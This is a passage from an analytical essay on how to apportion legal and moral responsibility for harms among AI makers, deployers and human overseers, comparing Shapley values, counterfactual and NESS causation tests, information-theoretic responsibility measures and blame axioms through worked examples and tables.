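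Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the Shapley value to harms that depend on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. If both brake, the first has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance, and they collide only if neither stops. In fact neither brakes and they crash. To value a coalition, Mu and Najib keep its members' actual conduct and assume that everyone else acts to make the harm as unlikely as possible:

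$$v(\emptyset) = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12, \quad v(\{1\}) = 0.6, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0.2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1.$$

The shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.48 + 0.8) = 0.64, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.08 + 0.4) = 0.24.$$

The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that care could not have removed. The first car has a larger share because it was better able to stop. This fits the intuition that responsibility grows with control. The Shapley value would likewise give a small share to an overseer whose override seldom works.

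### Does an equal contribution deserve an equal share?

In the earlier example of the wrong drug and the wrong line, symmetry gives the maker and the nurse 45 units each. The maker may have had years and a team of safety engineers, while the nurse may have had a minute at the end of a long shift. This difference doesn't change the split, because $v$ records only how much harm each combination of conduct produces. The function $v$ also doesn't record whose job it was to prevent the harm, which mattered a good deal to the jurors Nguyen and colleagues studied.

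Weights are a poor remedy, for the reason already given. Friedenberg and Halpern's approach seems better because it builds the difficulty of acting well into the game, so the harder it was for the nurse to check, the less blame there is for not checking. It still leaves out duties, and Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that legal responsibility also depends on how far each party departed from a norm. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do so that investigators can reconstruct failures, separates responsibility from accountability. It uses the Shapley value for responsibility, then assigns accountability to the people and organisations behind the agents, weighted by what they could foresee and control, and leaves the final judgement to people.

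Friedenberg and Halpern think that the philosopher David Cooper would reject efficiency for some collective wrongs. He compared these wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for any particular part of it. *HANSARD* includes a measure of the proportion of the total that comes from the parties' interaction instead of their separate effects. In the basic case it is 60 out of 90, or two thirds. Cooper may be right about blame, but a court that wants a victim's medical costs paid in full has to divide the 60 units somehow, and halving them is at least a simple convention.

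### Who decides what counts as careful?

The shares also depend on the baseline, which is the standard of careful conduct that each party's actions are compared with. The 10 unavoidable units don't affect the shares, because subtracting the empty coalition's value from every coalition leaves all the marginal contributions unchanged (*Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, 2026). The table keeps everyone's actual conduct the same as in the basic case and changes only the standard.

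| Standard of care | Harm to divide | Maker's share | Overseer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Less demanding for the overseer | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| The maker need only match its industry, and did | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| The overseer need only do what most people could, and did | 80 | 80 | 0 |

In the second row, an overseer who meets the easier standard is assumed to catch fewer of a bad design's errors, so the maker's carelessness alone brings the harm to 70 instead of 30. In the third row, the maker's actual design counts as careful. Harm would have been 30 with a careful overseer, so the overseer is blamed for the whole difference between 30 and 100. In the last row, the overseer's actual attention counts as good enough, so the maker is blamed for the difference between 20 and 100. The overseer's share can range from 0 to 70, and each of the four divisions satisfies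 all of Shapley's axioms.

Someone has to choose this standard in each formal method. Mu and Najib compare the parties with agents who do everything possible to avoid the harm, which few drivers could do after three hours on an empty road. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to trace a disaster to individual actions and measures risk against a "safe baseline". In Friedenberg and Halpern's method, someone must choose the beliefs, the costs and $N$, and they accept that society may prefer different ones from the person's own. For overseers, the most defensible baseline is what a competent person could do with the same workload, training and screen. If nobody could have caught the error under those conditions, the overseer becomes a null player.

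The analyst also has to decide what counts as conduct and what counts as circumstance. Suppose the first car in the snow had brakes as bad as the second's, with a 0.6 chance of failing to stop. Its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, and the second car's would rise from 0.24 to 0.32. The total would fall from 0.88 to 0.64, and the missing 0.24 would count as bad luck. That makes sense if nobody chose the brakes. If the maker chose them to save money, the calculation treats a design decision as bad luck. The same error occurs when an analysis treats a reviewer's limit of eight seconds per case as given and leaves out the deployer who set it.

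### Splitting one maker into two

The Shapley value depends on the number of parties, which companies can partly control. Suppose the maker splits into two companies, one for the AI model and one for the alerts, while the product, the overseer and the harm stay the same. If either company's carelessness is enough to make the design bad, the overseer's carelessness adds 10 when the overseer comes first in the order and 70 otherwise. The overseer comes first in a third of the orders, so their share is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 70 = 50$. If the design is bad only when both companies are careless, the overseer's carelessness adds 70 only when the overseer comes last, and their share is 30.

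| Maker's structure | Makers' total share | Overseer's share |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 50 | 40 |
| Two companies, either lapse is enough | 40 | 50 |
| Two companies, both lapses are necessary | 60 | 30 |

If five companies were involved and any one of them could spoil the design, the overseer's share would be 60. A modern car or medical system has many suppliers, so the effect could be large even if nobody tried to exploit it.

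Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study the same weakness in payments for AI training data. Two providers have data that are worthless separately and worth 1 together, so each gets ½. If one splits its data between two accounts, and all three portions are necessary, its total rises to ⅔. They prove that no method can pay exact Shapley values to the reported accounts and also stop people gaining by splitting. With blame, the parties want smaller shares, so they are tempted to split when one lapse is enough to cause the harm. They may also gain more than data providers can. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows that splitting in two can at most double a voter's Shapley share, but can cut it by a factor that grows with the number of voters.

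The Banzhaf index only partly solves the problem. In voting games, two players' combined power always equals that of the single player they would form by merging, according to *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013). Likewise, the two companies in the running example still get 50 together. But the overseer's share becomes 55 if either company's lapse is enough and 25 if both are necessary, so the shares add up to 105 or 75 instead of 90.

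A maker and a deployer might also try to shift blame without founding a new company, by agreeing on a new account of which of them did what. Basteck and Huettner prove that this cannot change their combined Shapley share as long as it leaves everyone else's marginal contributions unchanged. The protection fails if the new account makes the overseer's checks look more important than they were. With three or more parties, the only efficient and symmetric rule that also prevents this kind of shift is equal division, which would assign a powerless overseer as much blame as everyone else.

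Burnat and Davidson remedy splitting by treating linked accounts as one participant before calculating anything. For companies, that would mean grouping a maker with its subsidiaries, which ownership records make fairly easy. It is harder to decide whether to group the maker with an independent supplier that built the alerts to the maker's specification, or with a hospital that changed the alert thresholds after installation. If they count as separate parties, the overseer's share depends on how many there are.

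## What do counterfactual and proportional causation rules say instead?

To decide whether someone caused a harm, a court usually applies the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test needs only one comparison for each party, whereas calculating the Shapley value involves imagining the parties becoming careless one at a time. That one comparison is enough to clear a powerless overseer, because the harm stays at 100 however carefully that person watches.

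In the basic case, the counterfactual test charges the maker 80 and the overseer 70 for an avoidable harm of 90, because both pay for the 60 units that arise only when both are careless. When either lapse alone would be enough to cause the harm, neither counts as a cause, so the test wrongly charges nobody.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) give an example of the same failure in a case with a good outcome. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes two people, but all three help. The jogger would still have been freed if any one of the walkers had not helped, so under the but-for test none of them caused the rescue.

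The usual repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from an older idea. Under this test, an action is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual events and conditions that together were enough for the outcome. Any two of the walkers form such a set, and each of them is necessary to it, so all three caused the rescue. When either of two lapses is enough for the harm, each is a sufficient set on its own, so both are causes. An overseer whose override didn't work is still not a cause, because every sufficient set that contains their inattention would be sufficient without it.

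Who counts as a cause can depend on the timing of events. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's throw would also have broken the bottle, so a crude model counts him as a cause. A better model also records whose rock hit the bottle, and then only Suzy is a cause. Similarly, if software has already delivered a lethal dose when a nurse connects the wrong line, investigators would need the logs to determine whether the nurse caused the death. Chockler and Halpern suspect that a court would hold Billy partly responsible anyway.

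Even with the timing settled, the NESS test determines only whether a party shares responsibility, not how large its share is.

### How close was each party to making the difference?

Chockler and Halpern turn the yes or no into a number. They use a definition of cause by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows one to imagine changes in other people's conduct and then ask whether the outcome would depend on the action. If $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed before it does, the degree of responsibility is

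$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

and it is zero for anything that is not a cause. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six has a degree of 1.

The maker and the overseer each have a degree of responsibility of 1 if the harm occurred only because both lapsed, and 1/2 if either lapse was enough to cause it. If the overseer could not have prevented the harm, the overseer's degree is 0 and the maker's is 1. These degrees cannot be used as shares of the damages, because they add up to 2 when both lapses were necessary and to 1 in the other two cases.

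They also give odd results when several people oversee the same system. Suppose three doctors vote on whether to follow an AI system's recommendation, the majority decides, and the patient comes to harm. If all three voted yes, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If one voted no, the other two each have a degree of 1, so their colleague's dissent doubles their responsibility for the same vote. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that a single voter who decides an election 1–0 gets the same score as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although the winning voters in the larger election could reasonably feel that responsibility was spread more widely.

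Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected to bear, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman who holds it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who accepts a fatal recommendation can similarly be fully responsible and almost blameless, if nothing suggested that it was wrong. The analyst can use what the doctor believed before acting, what the doctor should have believed or what the doctor believed after the death, and according to Chockler and Halpern, each has been used in some legal theories.

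*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the blameworthiness formula on which Friedenberg and Halpern built their method for groups. The formula depends only on how much the action raised the risk and how burdensome the alternative would have been, whereas the degree of responsibility depends on who was decisive.

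The formula gives very small numbers for routine oversight. Suppose an AI system makes a harmful error in 2% of cases and a reviewer who checks its work catches half of the errors. Skipping a check raises the risk from 1% to 2%, so the reviewer's blameworthiness is at most 0.01. This holds even when the check would have caught the error and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is therefore 1. A low number makes sense for trusting a reliable tool once, which is a minor fault. But a reviewer who skips 1,000 checks lets through about ten harmful errors that checking would have caught, and the formula still assigns at most 0.01 to each skipped check.

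The maker's blameworthiness depends heavily on how the analyst describes the harm. Suppose a careful design would also have halved the error rate. The maker's blameworthiness for harm to one particular patient is then 0.01, the same as the reviewer's. Its blameworthiness for the outcome "at least one of 1,000 patients is harmed" is below 0.0001, because someone would almost certainly have been harmed under either design.

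### Shares in proportion to causal contribution

One way to get shares that add up to the total is to measure each party's causal contribution and scale the results. One measure is the amount each party's carelessness would have added alone, which is 20 units for the maker and 10 for the overseer. Dividing the 90 units in that ratio gives shares of 60 and 30. Another measure is the amount each could have prevented, 80 and 70, which gives shares of 48 and 42. The Shapley value's shares, 50 and 40, lie in between. The table applies both measures to the other cases, including those where the maker has split into two companies.

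| Case | By harm done alone (maker side / overseer) | By but-for harm (maker side / overseer) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 60 / 30 | 48 / 42 |
| Powerless overseer | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Either lapse is enough | 45 / 45 | no answer |
| Harm only if both lapse | no answer | 45 / 45 |
| Basic case, two makers, either can spoil the design | 72 / 18 | 0 / 90 |
| Basic case, two makers, design bad only if both lapse | 0 / 90 | 63 / 27 |

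"No answer" means that both measured contributions are zero, so there is no ratio to use. The last two rows are more worrying because, in each, one version of the rule assigns all responsibility to the overseer. The but-for version does this when either company can spoil the design, since neither could have prevented anything by being careful alone. The other version does it when the design is bad only if both companies lapse, since neither does any harm alone. The Shapley value is also sensitive to splitting, but in these cases the overseer's share varies only between 30 and 50.

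Braham and van Hees build a more careful measure on the NESS test. They list every set of actual actions that was sufficient for the outcome and count the sets that would stop being sufficient without a given action. If $C_i$ is the collection of such sets for party $i$, that party's share is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\#C_i}{\sum_j \#C_j}.$$

They count sets that contain superfluous members, although many philosophers would leave those sets out. They justify this with the example of a five-member committee in which one member can pass a proposal alone, while the other four can pass it without that member only if at least three of them agree. All five vote yes. Leaving out the sets with superfluous members gives the powerful voter a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, which is absurd. Including them gives the powerful voter 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

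When only two parties are involved and each takes one action, the formula can only split responsibility evenly or assign it all to one party. In the basic case, the full harm of 100 would not have occurred without both lapses, so each party would pay 45. A finer split requires dividing a party's conduct into separate actions and adding up their shares.

Braham and van Hees's measure has the uncomfortable result that an overseer can be partly responsible for a harm they could not have prevented. To adapt one of their pollution examples, suppose a maker ships a medical device with two flaws, and the overseer is not paying attention. Flaw A harms the patient whatever anyone does. Flaw B is enough to harm the patient only if the overseer is inattentive. Flaw A is critical to three sufficient sets, and flaw B and the inattention to one each, so the maker gets 4/5 of the responsibility for causing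 the harm and the overseer gets 1/5. The but-for test gives the overseer no responsibility, because flaw A would have harmed the patient anyway. The Shapley value also gives the overseer none when it treats the maker as one party.

Braham and van Hees accept the equivalent result for two firms that poison a river. They think the smaller polluter shouldn't be let off on the grounds that the fish would have died anyway. That is persuasive when someone has chosen to dump toxins, but much less so when someone's attention lapsed and the machine would have harmed the patient regardless.

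Dividing responsibility by action has one clear advantage, which is that ownership does not affect the shares. If three firms each dump enough toxin to kill the fish, each gets 1/3. If one of them buys another and dumps both toxins, it gets 2/3, and the remaining firm still gets 1/3. Likewise, an AI system's maker could not change the overseer's share by splitting itself up. But someone has to count the actions. Twelve misleading alerts on a screen could count as one bad design choice or twelve, and three hours of inattention could count as one lapse or hundreds. Braham and van Hees assume that each case has one appropriate description.

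### Does causation come in degrees?

Some critics would reject all of these measures because they think something either is a cause or is not. Braham and van Hees agree that this is true within any single sufficient set. If one voter has 35 votes and another has 20, and together they pass a proposal that needs 51, the first voter is no more of a cause than the second, since the proposal needed both. But one action can be necessary to more sufficient sets than another, and Braham and van Hees hold that this is what people mean, or should mean, when they say it contributed more.

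A critic can reply that the sets are only different ways of describing one event. The patient in the last example was harmed once, and nothing in the device or the ward corresponds to the fraction 4/5. This objection seems right to me about the metaphysics, but a court could still use the fraction as a convention. It would then have to defend the convention as fair, not as a report of the causal facts.

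The philosopher Sara Bernstein has raised a related puzzle for the view that responsibility should be proportional to causal contribution. In one case, two assassins each fire a bullet that would have killed the victim on its own. In another, the two bullets kill only in combination. An assassin in the first case seems to contribute more, because the shot was sufficient for the death, but also seems to contribute less, because the victim would have died without it. The two proportional versions in the table differ in the same way. Measuring the harm a lapse would have done alone gives a lot of weight to a lapse that was sufficient and none to one that mattered only in combination. Measuring but-for harm reverses that ranking.

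Someone who denies that causation has degrees can answer that all four assassins are causes, and that any difference in responsibility must come from their intentions or duties. Braham and van Hees's measure gives each assassin half in both cases, so it avoids the conflict without explaining why it arose. Another answer is that responsibility need not follow causal shares, which one of Braham and van Hees's examples supports. A junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner, while a senior officer who could countermand the order stands by in silence. Their causal shares are equal, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible. An overseer who can override an AI system has the senior officer's authority, but often lacks the knowledge that made the officer's silence so bad.

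### Paying for the probability of having caused the harm

Lawyers also use "proportional" in a different sense, to deal with uncertainty about who or what caused a harm. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) describes the general rule in tort law, under which a court treats a cause that is more likely than not as certain and awards either full damages or none. Under the proportional alternative, the court awards damages in proportion to the probability of causation.

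In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. His neighbour Glenn catches a cold, which costs him $300. The probability that Glenn would have stayed well without the spraying is one third (10 of the 30 percentage points). Glenn gets nothing under the all-or-nothing rule and $100 under the proportional rule.

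The difference between the rules matters more when the same thing happens to many people. Among 100 neighbours, the spraying causes ten extra colds, which cost $3,000. Proportional payments to all 30 people with colds also come to $3,000, while the all-or-nothing rule makes Joe pay nothing. If the spraying raised the risk to 50%, the all-or-nothing rule would make him pay for all 50 colds, although he caused only 30. This is a strong argument for holding software makers proportionally liable, because software repeats the same fault across many cases. If a maker's confusing display raised the rate of missed tumours from 4% to 6%, it would cause a third of the misses, but under the all-or-nothing rule the maker might never pay for any of them.

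The method works best when exactly one party caused the harm and nobody knows which. If a car's log is missing and there is a 70% chance that the human was steering, a 70/30 division covers the whole loss. The method works less well when both parties were careless. Suppose the basic case describes 100 accidents a year, of which a careful overseer would have prevented 70 and a careful maker 80. If care never causes accidents of its own, the probability that a given accident was due to the overseer's carelessness is 0.7, and the probability that it was due to the maker's is 0.8. Together the parties would pay for 150 accidents a year when only 100 happened, the same double counting as under the but-for test. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each party would count as a cause of all 100, including the ten that nobody could have prevented.

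### How much of the decision was the human's?

None of these rules was designed for people working with AI systems. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to measure how much a human adds to the decisions that a human and a machine make together. If $Z$ is the final decision and $Y$ is everything the system contributes, the human's share is

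$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

Here $H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The denominator is an outsider's uncertainty about the decision before seeing the system's output, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The human's share is 0 if the output settles the decision and 1 if the output reveals nothing about it.

Suppose a system recommends treatment for half of its patients, and a doctor follows its advice 90% of the time, whether the advice is to treat or not. Before seeing the advice, an outsider has 1 bit of uncertainty about the doctor's decision. Afterwards the uncertainty is

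$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the doctor's share is 47%. If the doctor follows the advice 99% of the time, it is 8%.

The measure captures only influence. A doctor who checks every case and agrees with an excellent system 99% of the time gets the same 8% as one who clicks "accept" almost every time without looking. A doctor who ignores the advice and tosses a coin gets 100%. The measure also covers all decisions, good and bad, so a doctor with an 8% share could still be the only person who got a fatal case wrong.

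Douer and Meyer then calculate what the share would be if people made the best possible use of the system's output and their own observations. The share depends most on sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell one kind of case from another, such as a real target from a false one. When the system's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, the human's share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. The results assume that each kind of error has the same value for the human as for the system. If those values differ a lot, the human has reason to rely less even on a much better system. In the model, the share is the same whether the human must approve each action or can only veto it, provided that the human has the same information and time. People who rated the nurse in the hospital experiment also treated these two roles almost alike.

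People do not follow the model exactly. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to play quality inspectors and judge from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's conclusion. The experimenters varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the system was.

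| Participant's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Human share predicted by the model | Human share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

Participants relied more on the better system, as the model predicts. But those who were bad at the task and had a good system kept nearly half of the influence, when they should have kept about an eighth. They overrated their own judgement and would have scored better by always following the light. In a second experiment, 30 other students in the same position had a measured share of 43%. When the system instead wrongly flagged 65% of the good products to avoid missing defective ones, their share rose to 85%, while the model predicted 73%.

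Douer and Meyer conclude that a person who works with a far better system will have only a small causal share, even in a job with a lot of formal authority. This follows from their model, but the experiments support it only for people who know when to defer. Participants who worked with such a system had a substantial share because they interfered too much. A low share can therefore be a sign of good judgement, which is a problem for any policy that treats a large human contribution as proof of meaningful control.

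An average over many decisions cannot settle who answers for one accident, so Douer and Meyer later added two measures for single events. One compares the conclusion a person should have drawn from all the evidence with the conclusions they would have drawn from the system's information alone and from their own observations alone. The closer the full conclusion is to the system's, the smaller the human's share. The other measures how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew:

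$$\text{Reasonableness} = \frac{e^{U(\text{action taken})}}{e^{U(\text{best action})}},$$

where $U$ is the expected benefit of an action, or minus its expected cost.

Suppose a nurse loses 1 unit by answering an alarm and 10 by missing a real emergency. If only 5% of alarms are real, ignoring one has an expected loss of 0.5. This is less than the loss from answering, so ignoring the alarm has a reasonableness of 1, even if the patient dies. If 30% are real, the expected loss from ignoring one is 3, which is 2 more than from answering, so its reasonableness is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. This handles false alarms well, because a nurse is not held responsible for a maker's useless warnings. But the exact number means little, because it depends on the choice of units. Measuring the same losses in units a tenth of the size would turn $e^{-2}$ into $e^{-20}$, which is practically zero.

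### Who answers when the system asks for help?

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider a common arrangement in which an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. For each error, they ask whether the system flagged the case for human review and whether a human working alone would have made the same error.

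| | System flagged the case | System did not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone would also have erred | Human | AI system and designer of the flagging mechanism |
| A human alone would have been right | AI system and designer of the flagging mechanism | AI system and designer of the flagging mechanism |

Since an AI system cannot pay, its share of responsibility falls to the maker or deployer. Either could be the designer of the flagging mechanism. For example, a hospital deploying the system might choose how confident the system must be before it decides alone. The rule provides no way to divide responsibility between the two.

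Qi and colleagues tested the rule on 5,863 chest X-rays, using a simple neural network as the AI system and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The combined system made 73 errors that the stand-in doctor would have avoided alone, and the rule assigns all of them to the AI. It also made 85 errors that the stand-in would have made too. The system had flagged only two of these, so under the rule the human is responsible for two of the 158 errors.

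The two errors assigned to the human are the wrong ones, even though so low a number looks lenient. By definition, the human is responsible only for flagged errors that a human alone would also have made, which Qi and colleagues describe as beyond the abilities of both human and machine. Under this definition, if the system passes an unreadable scan to a doctor, the doctor is responsible for misreading it, although human review could not have prevented the error. A doctor who would have read the scan correctly alone, but gave in to the system's wrong suggestion, is not responsible. The X-ray test provides little evidence about that situation, because a neural network that reads each scan independently cannot give in to a wrong suggestion.

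The rule is equally strict with the AI side, assigning it the 83 unflagged errors that the stand-in would also have made, even though asking for help would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but justify it by the standard a responsible AI system should meet, which includes considering whether human help might reduce the risk. This is a judgement about duty, and it can be a good reason to criticise an overconfident system, but it does not show that the failure to ask caused the harm.

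Much of the trouble comes from comparing the human's decision with what the same person would have decided alone. A doctor might misread a scan alone because nobody could read it or because the doctor is careless, and the rule treats both cases alike. Comparing the doctor with a competent person in the same conditions would excuse only the doctor whose scan was unreadable. This baseline also suits the Shapley value.

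## Which desirable axioms contradict one another?

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no division rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and performance monotonicity in every case. The Shapley value satisfies the first three. Performance monotonicity, which they introduced, requires that a party's blame not go up when it changes its conduct in a way that makes the joint result better or leaves it the same, while everyone else acts as before. Without this condition, a party can sometimes lower its blame by making the result worse.

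Their calculation starts from what the parties actually did. For each coalition $S$, $\Delta_S$ is the most harm its members could have avoided by changing their conduct while everyone else's stayed fixed. In the basic case, the maker could have avoided 80 units, the overseer 70 and the two together 90, so the Shapley value again assigns 50 to the maker and 40 to the overseer. The results differ from those of the earlier approach only when one party's best conduct depends on what the other is doing.

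The proof uses two parties with three options each. Suppose, for example, that the maker of an AI system and a hospital both know of a fault in it. Each can ignore the fault, patch it or repair it, and a patch by either stops a repair from working. The table gives the harm.

| | Hospital ignores | Hospital patches | Hospital repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker ignores | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Maker patches | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
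| Maker repairs | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

If both ignore the fault, the harm is 2, and either could have removed it with a repair. Symmetry and efficiency therefore assign each of them a blame of 1. If the maker instead patches the fault and the hospital still ignores it, the harm falls to 1.1. The hospital can no longer reduce the harm, and the maker could have removed all of it by itself. The null-player axiom therefore assigns the hospital 0, and efficiency assigns the maker 1.1. The maker's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it reduced the harm, which performance monotonicity forbids.

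Treating the parties unequally does not help. By the same reasoning, the hospital must get 1.1 if it patches the fault and the maker ignores it. Performance monotonicity then requires each party to get at least 1.1 when both ignore the fault. That makes 2.2, and there are only 2 units to divide. So a rule that always gives the maker a heavier weight fails too, and one of the other three axioms has to go. Equal division gives up the null-player axiom and keeps the rest, but it blames powerless overseers. That leaves a choice between efficiency and performance monotonicity. (The economist Bengt Holmström found a related conflict in teams that divide everything they produce.)

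### A reviewer who does better and gets more blame

The maker's extra 0.1 can have a much larger effect than its size suggests. Suppose a doctor can check an AI system's recommendations lightly or heavily. Heavy checking catches some of a flawed system's errors, but it also delays treatment, with no benefit in return if the system is good.

| | Light checking | Heavy checking |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed AI | 60 | 50 |
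| Good AI | 0 | 30 |

The maker has shipped the flawed system. If the doctor checks lightly, the harm is 60. Starting from there, the doctor could avoid 10 by checking heavily. If the maker improved the system first, the harm would already be 0 and the doctor would have nothing to add. The doctor's Shapley share is

$$\phi_O = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 0) = 5.$$

If the doctor checks heavily, the harm is 50 and the doctor alone can do no better. But if the maker improved the system first, the doctor could then avoid 30 by checking less, so

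$$\phi_O = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 30) = 15.$$

The doctor's extra work reduces the harm by 10 but triples the doctor's blame, while the maker's share falls from 55 to 35. The doctor's share also rises by 10, from 0 to 10, if we measure everyone against the best joint conduct, as in the earlier calculations.

The doctor gets extra blame for how the same conduct would have turned out with a good system, which the maker failed to provide and the doctor had no way of getting. One could defend this result by saying that heavy checking is a poor way to work with a good system, but the doctor didn't have one. The extra blame also gives the doctor a reason to act as if the system were better than it is.

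### What the alternatives cost

Triantafyllou and colleagues consider several rules that do not satisfy efficiency. The simplest, marginal contribution, assigns each party the amount of harm that would not have occurred but for its conduct. It fully satisfies performance monotonicity because it holds everyone else's conduct fixed, but it can count the same harm twice.

Max-efficient rationality is much more cautious. It never gives a coalition more blame than that coalition could have avoided by itself, and it assigns as much as it can within those limits:

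$$\max_{\beta} \sum_i \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \le \Delta_S \ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

In the basic case, the limits allow the full 90, but the maker's share could be anything from 20 to 80, so someone has to add a tie-breaking rule. Max-efficient rationality may also violate symmetry or performance monotonicity.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It takes each coalition in turn and divides the harm that the coalition could have avoided equally among its pivotal members, meaning those whose conduct makes a difference to at least one coalition. Then it averages over all the coalitions. If $k_S$ is the number of pivotal parties in $S$, a pivotal party's share is

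$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1} \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Delta_S}{k_S},$$

and every other party gets zero. In the basic case, the maker gets $(80 + 45)/3 \approx 41.7$ and the overseer gets $(70 + 45)/3 \approx 38.3$. That comes to 80 and leaves 10 units unassigned.

The table compares the rules, with the maker's share first.

| Case | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation | Shapley value |
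|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 80 / 70 | 90 in total, split not fixed | 41.7 / 38.3 | 50 / 40 |
| Powerless overseer | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Either lapse is enough | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 15 | 45 / 45 |
| Flawed AI, light checking | 60 / 10 | 60 in total, split not fixed | 30 / 13.3 | 55 / 5 |
| Flawed AI, heavy checking | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 15 / 8.3 | 35 / 15 |

Average participation lowers the doctor's blame for heavy checking, as it should. But when the overseer is powerless, the maker pays only 60 of the 90 units, because the average includes the coalition of the overseer alone, who could have avoided nothing. The maker would pay all 90 if the analysis named only the maker, and about 51 if it included a second powerless overseer. A company could therefore reduce its share by adding people with no real control, which is a strong reason not to use this rule for damages.

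Average participation also satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares cases where the same parties are pivotal. If the patch in the proof reduced the harm from 2 to 1.6 instead of to 1.1, the blame of the party that applied it would rise from 1 to about 1.07. Scaling the shares up to cover the full harm would not help, because the scaled rule would be efficient and the impossibility proof would apply to it.

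### A simulated override

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rules on a simulation of human oversight. One agent steers across an eight-by-eight grid towards a goal worth 1 point. It loses 0.01 points for entering most squares, 0.02 for some and 0.5 for a few dangerous ones. The steering agent sometimes ignores these differences. A second agent can replace any move with the best one, but each override deducts 0.05 points. The second agent must decide whether to override without seeing the first agent's next move, so it relies on an estimate of how often that agent chooses well.

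The overriding agent performs best when its estimate of its partner is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation also assign it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value does not, so under the Shapley value the agent could reduce its blame by misjudging its partner. The simulation mainly confirms that this problem can arise in a setting that resembles supervision. It involved no people, so it cannot show whether real overseers would notice the incentive.

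In another simulation, four agents had to coordinate. When any one of them could have fixed the result alone, marginal contribution assigned too much blame in total. When at least two had to change together, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned none. Average participation assigned less as more agents had to change, and only the Shapley value always accounted for the full loss. This matters for AI systems because preventing many failures requires changes by both the maker and the deployer, such as a new alert and the staff to respond to it.

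### What if records are missing?

The rules so far assume that everyone's conduct is known. Triantafyllou and colleagues add an axiom, Blackstone consistency, for cases where it is not. It requires that a party never gets more blame under incomplete evidence than it would if all the facts were known. It is named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

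Suppose nobody recorded whether the doctor with the flawed system checked lightly or heavily. The Shapley shares are 55 for the maker and 5 for the doctor if the checking was light, and 35 and 15 if it was heavy. A cautious rule might assume the possibility with the least harm, which is heavy checking. The total is then never too high, but a doctor who in fact checked lightly gets 15 instead of 5. Blackstone consistency requires the rule to take the lowest possible share for each party separately, which gives the maker 35 and the doctor 5.

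In the simulations, treating an estimate of the agents' conduct as the truth typically over-blamed an agent, and the excess grew as the estimate became less certain. The Blackstone-consistent version of the Shapley value never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less total blame as uncertainty increased. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that under-blaming can encourage bad conduct.

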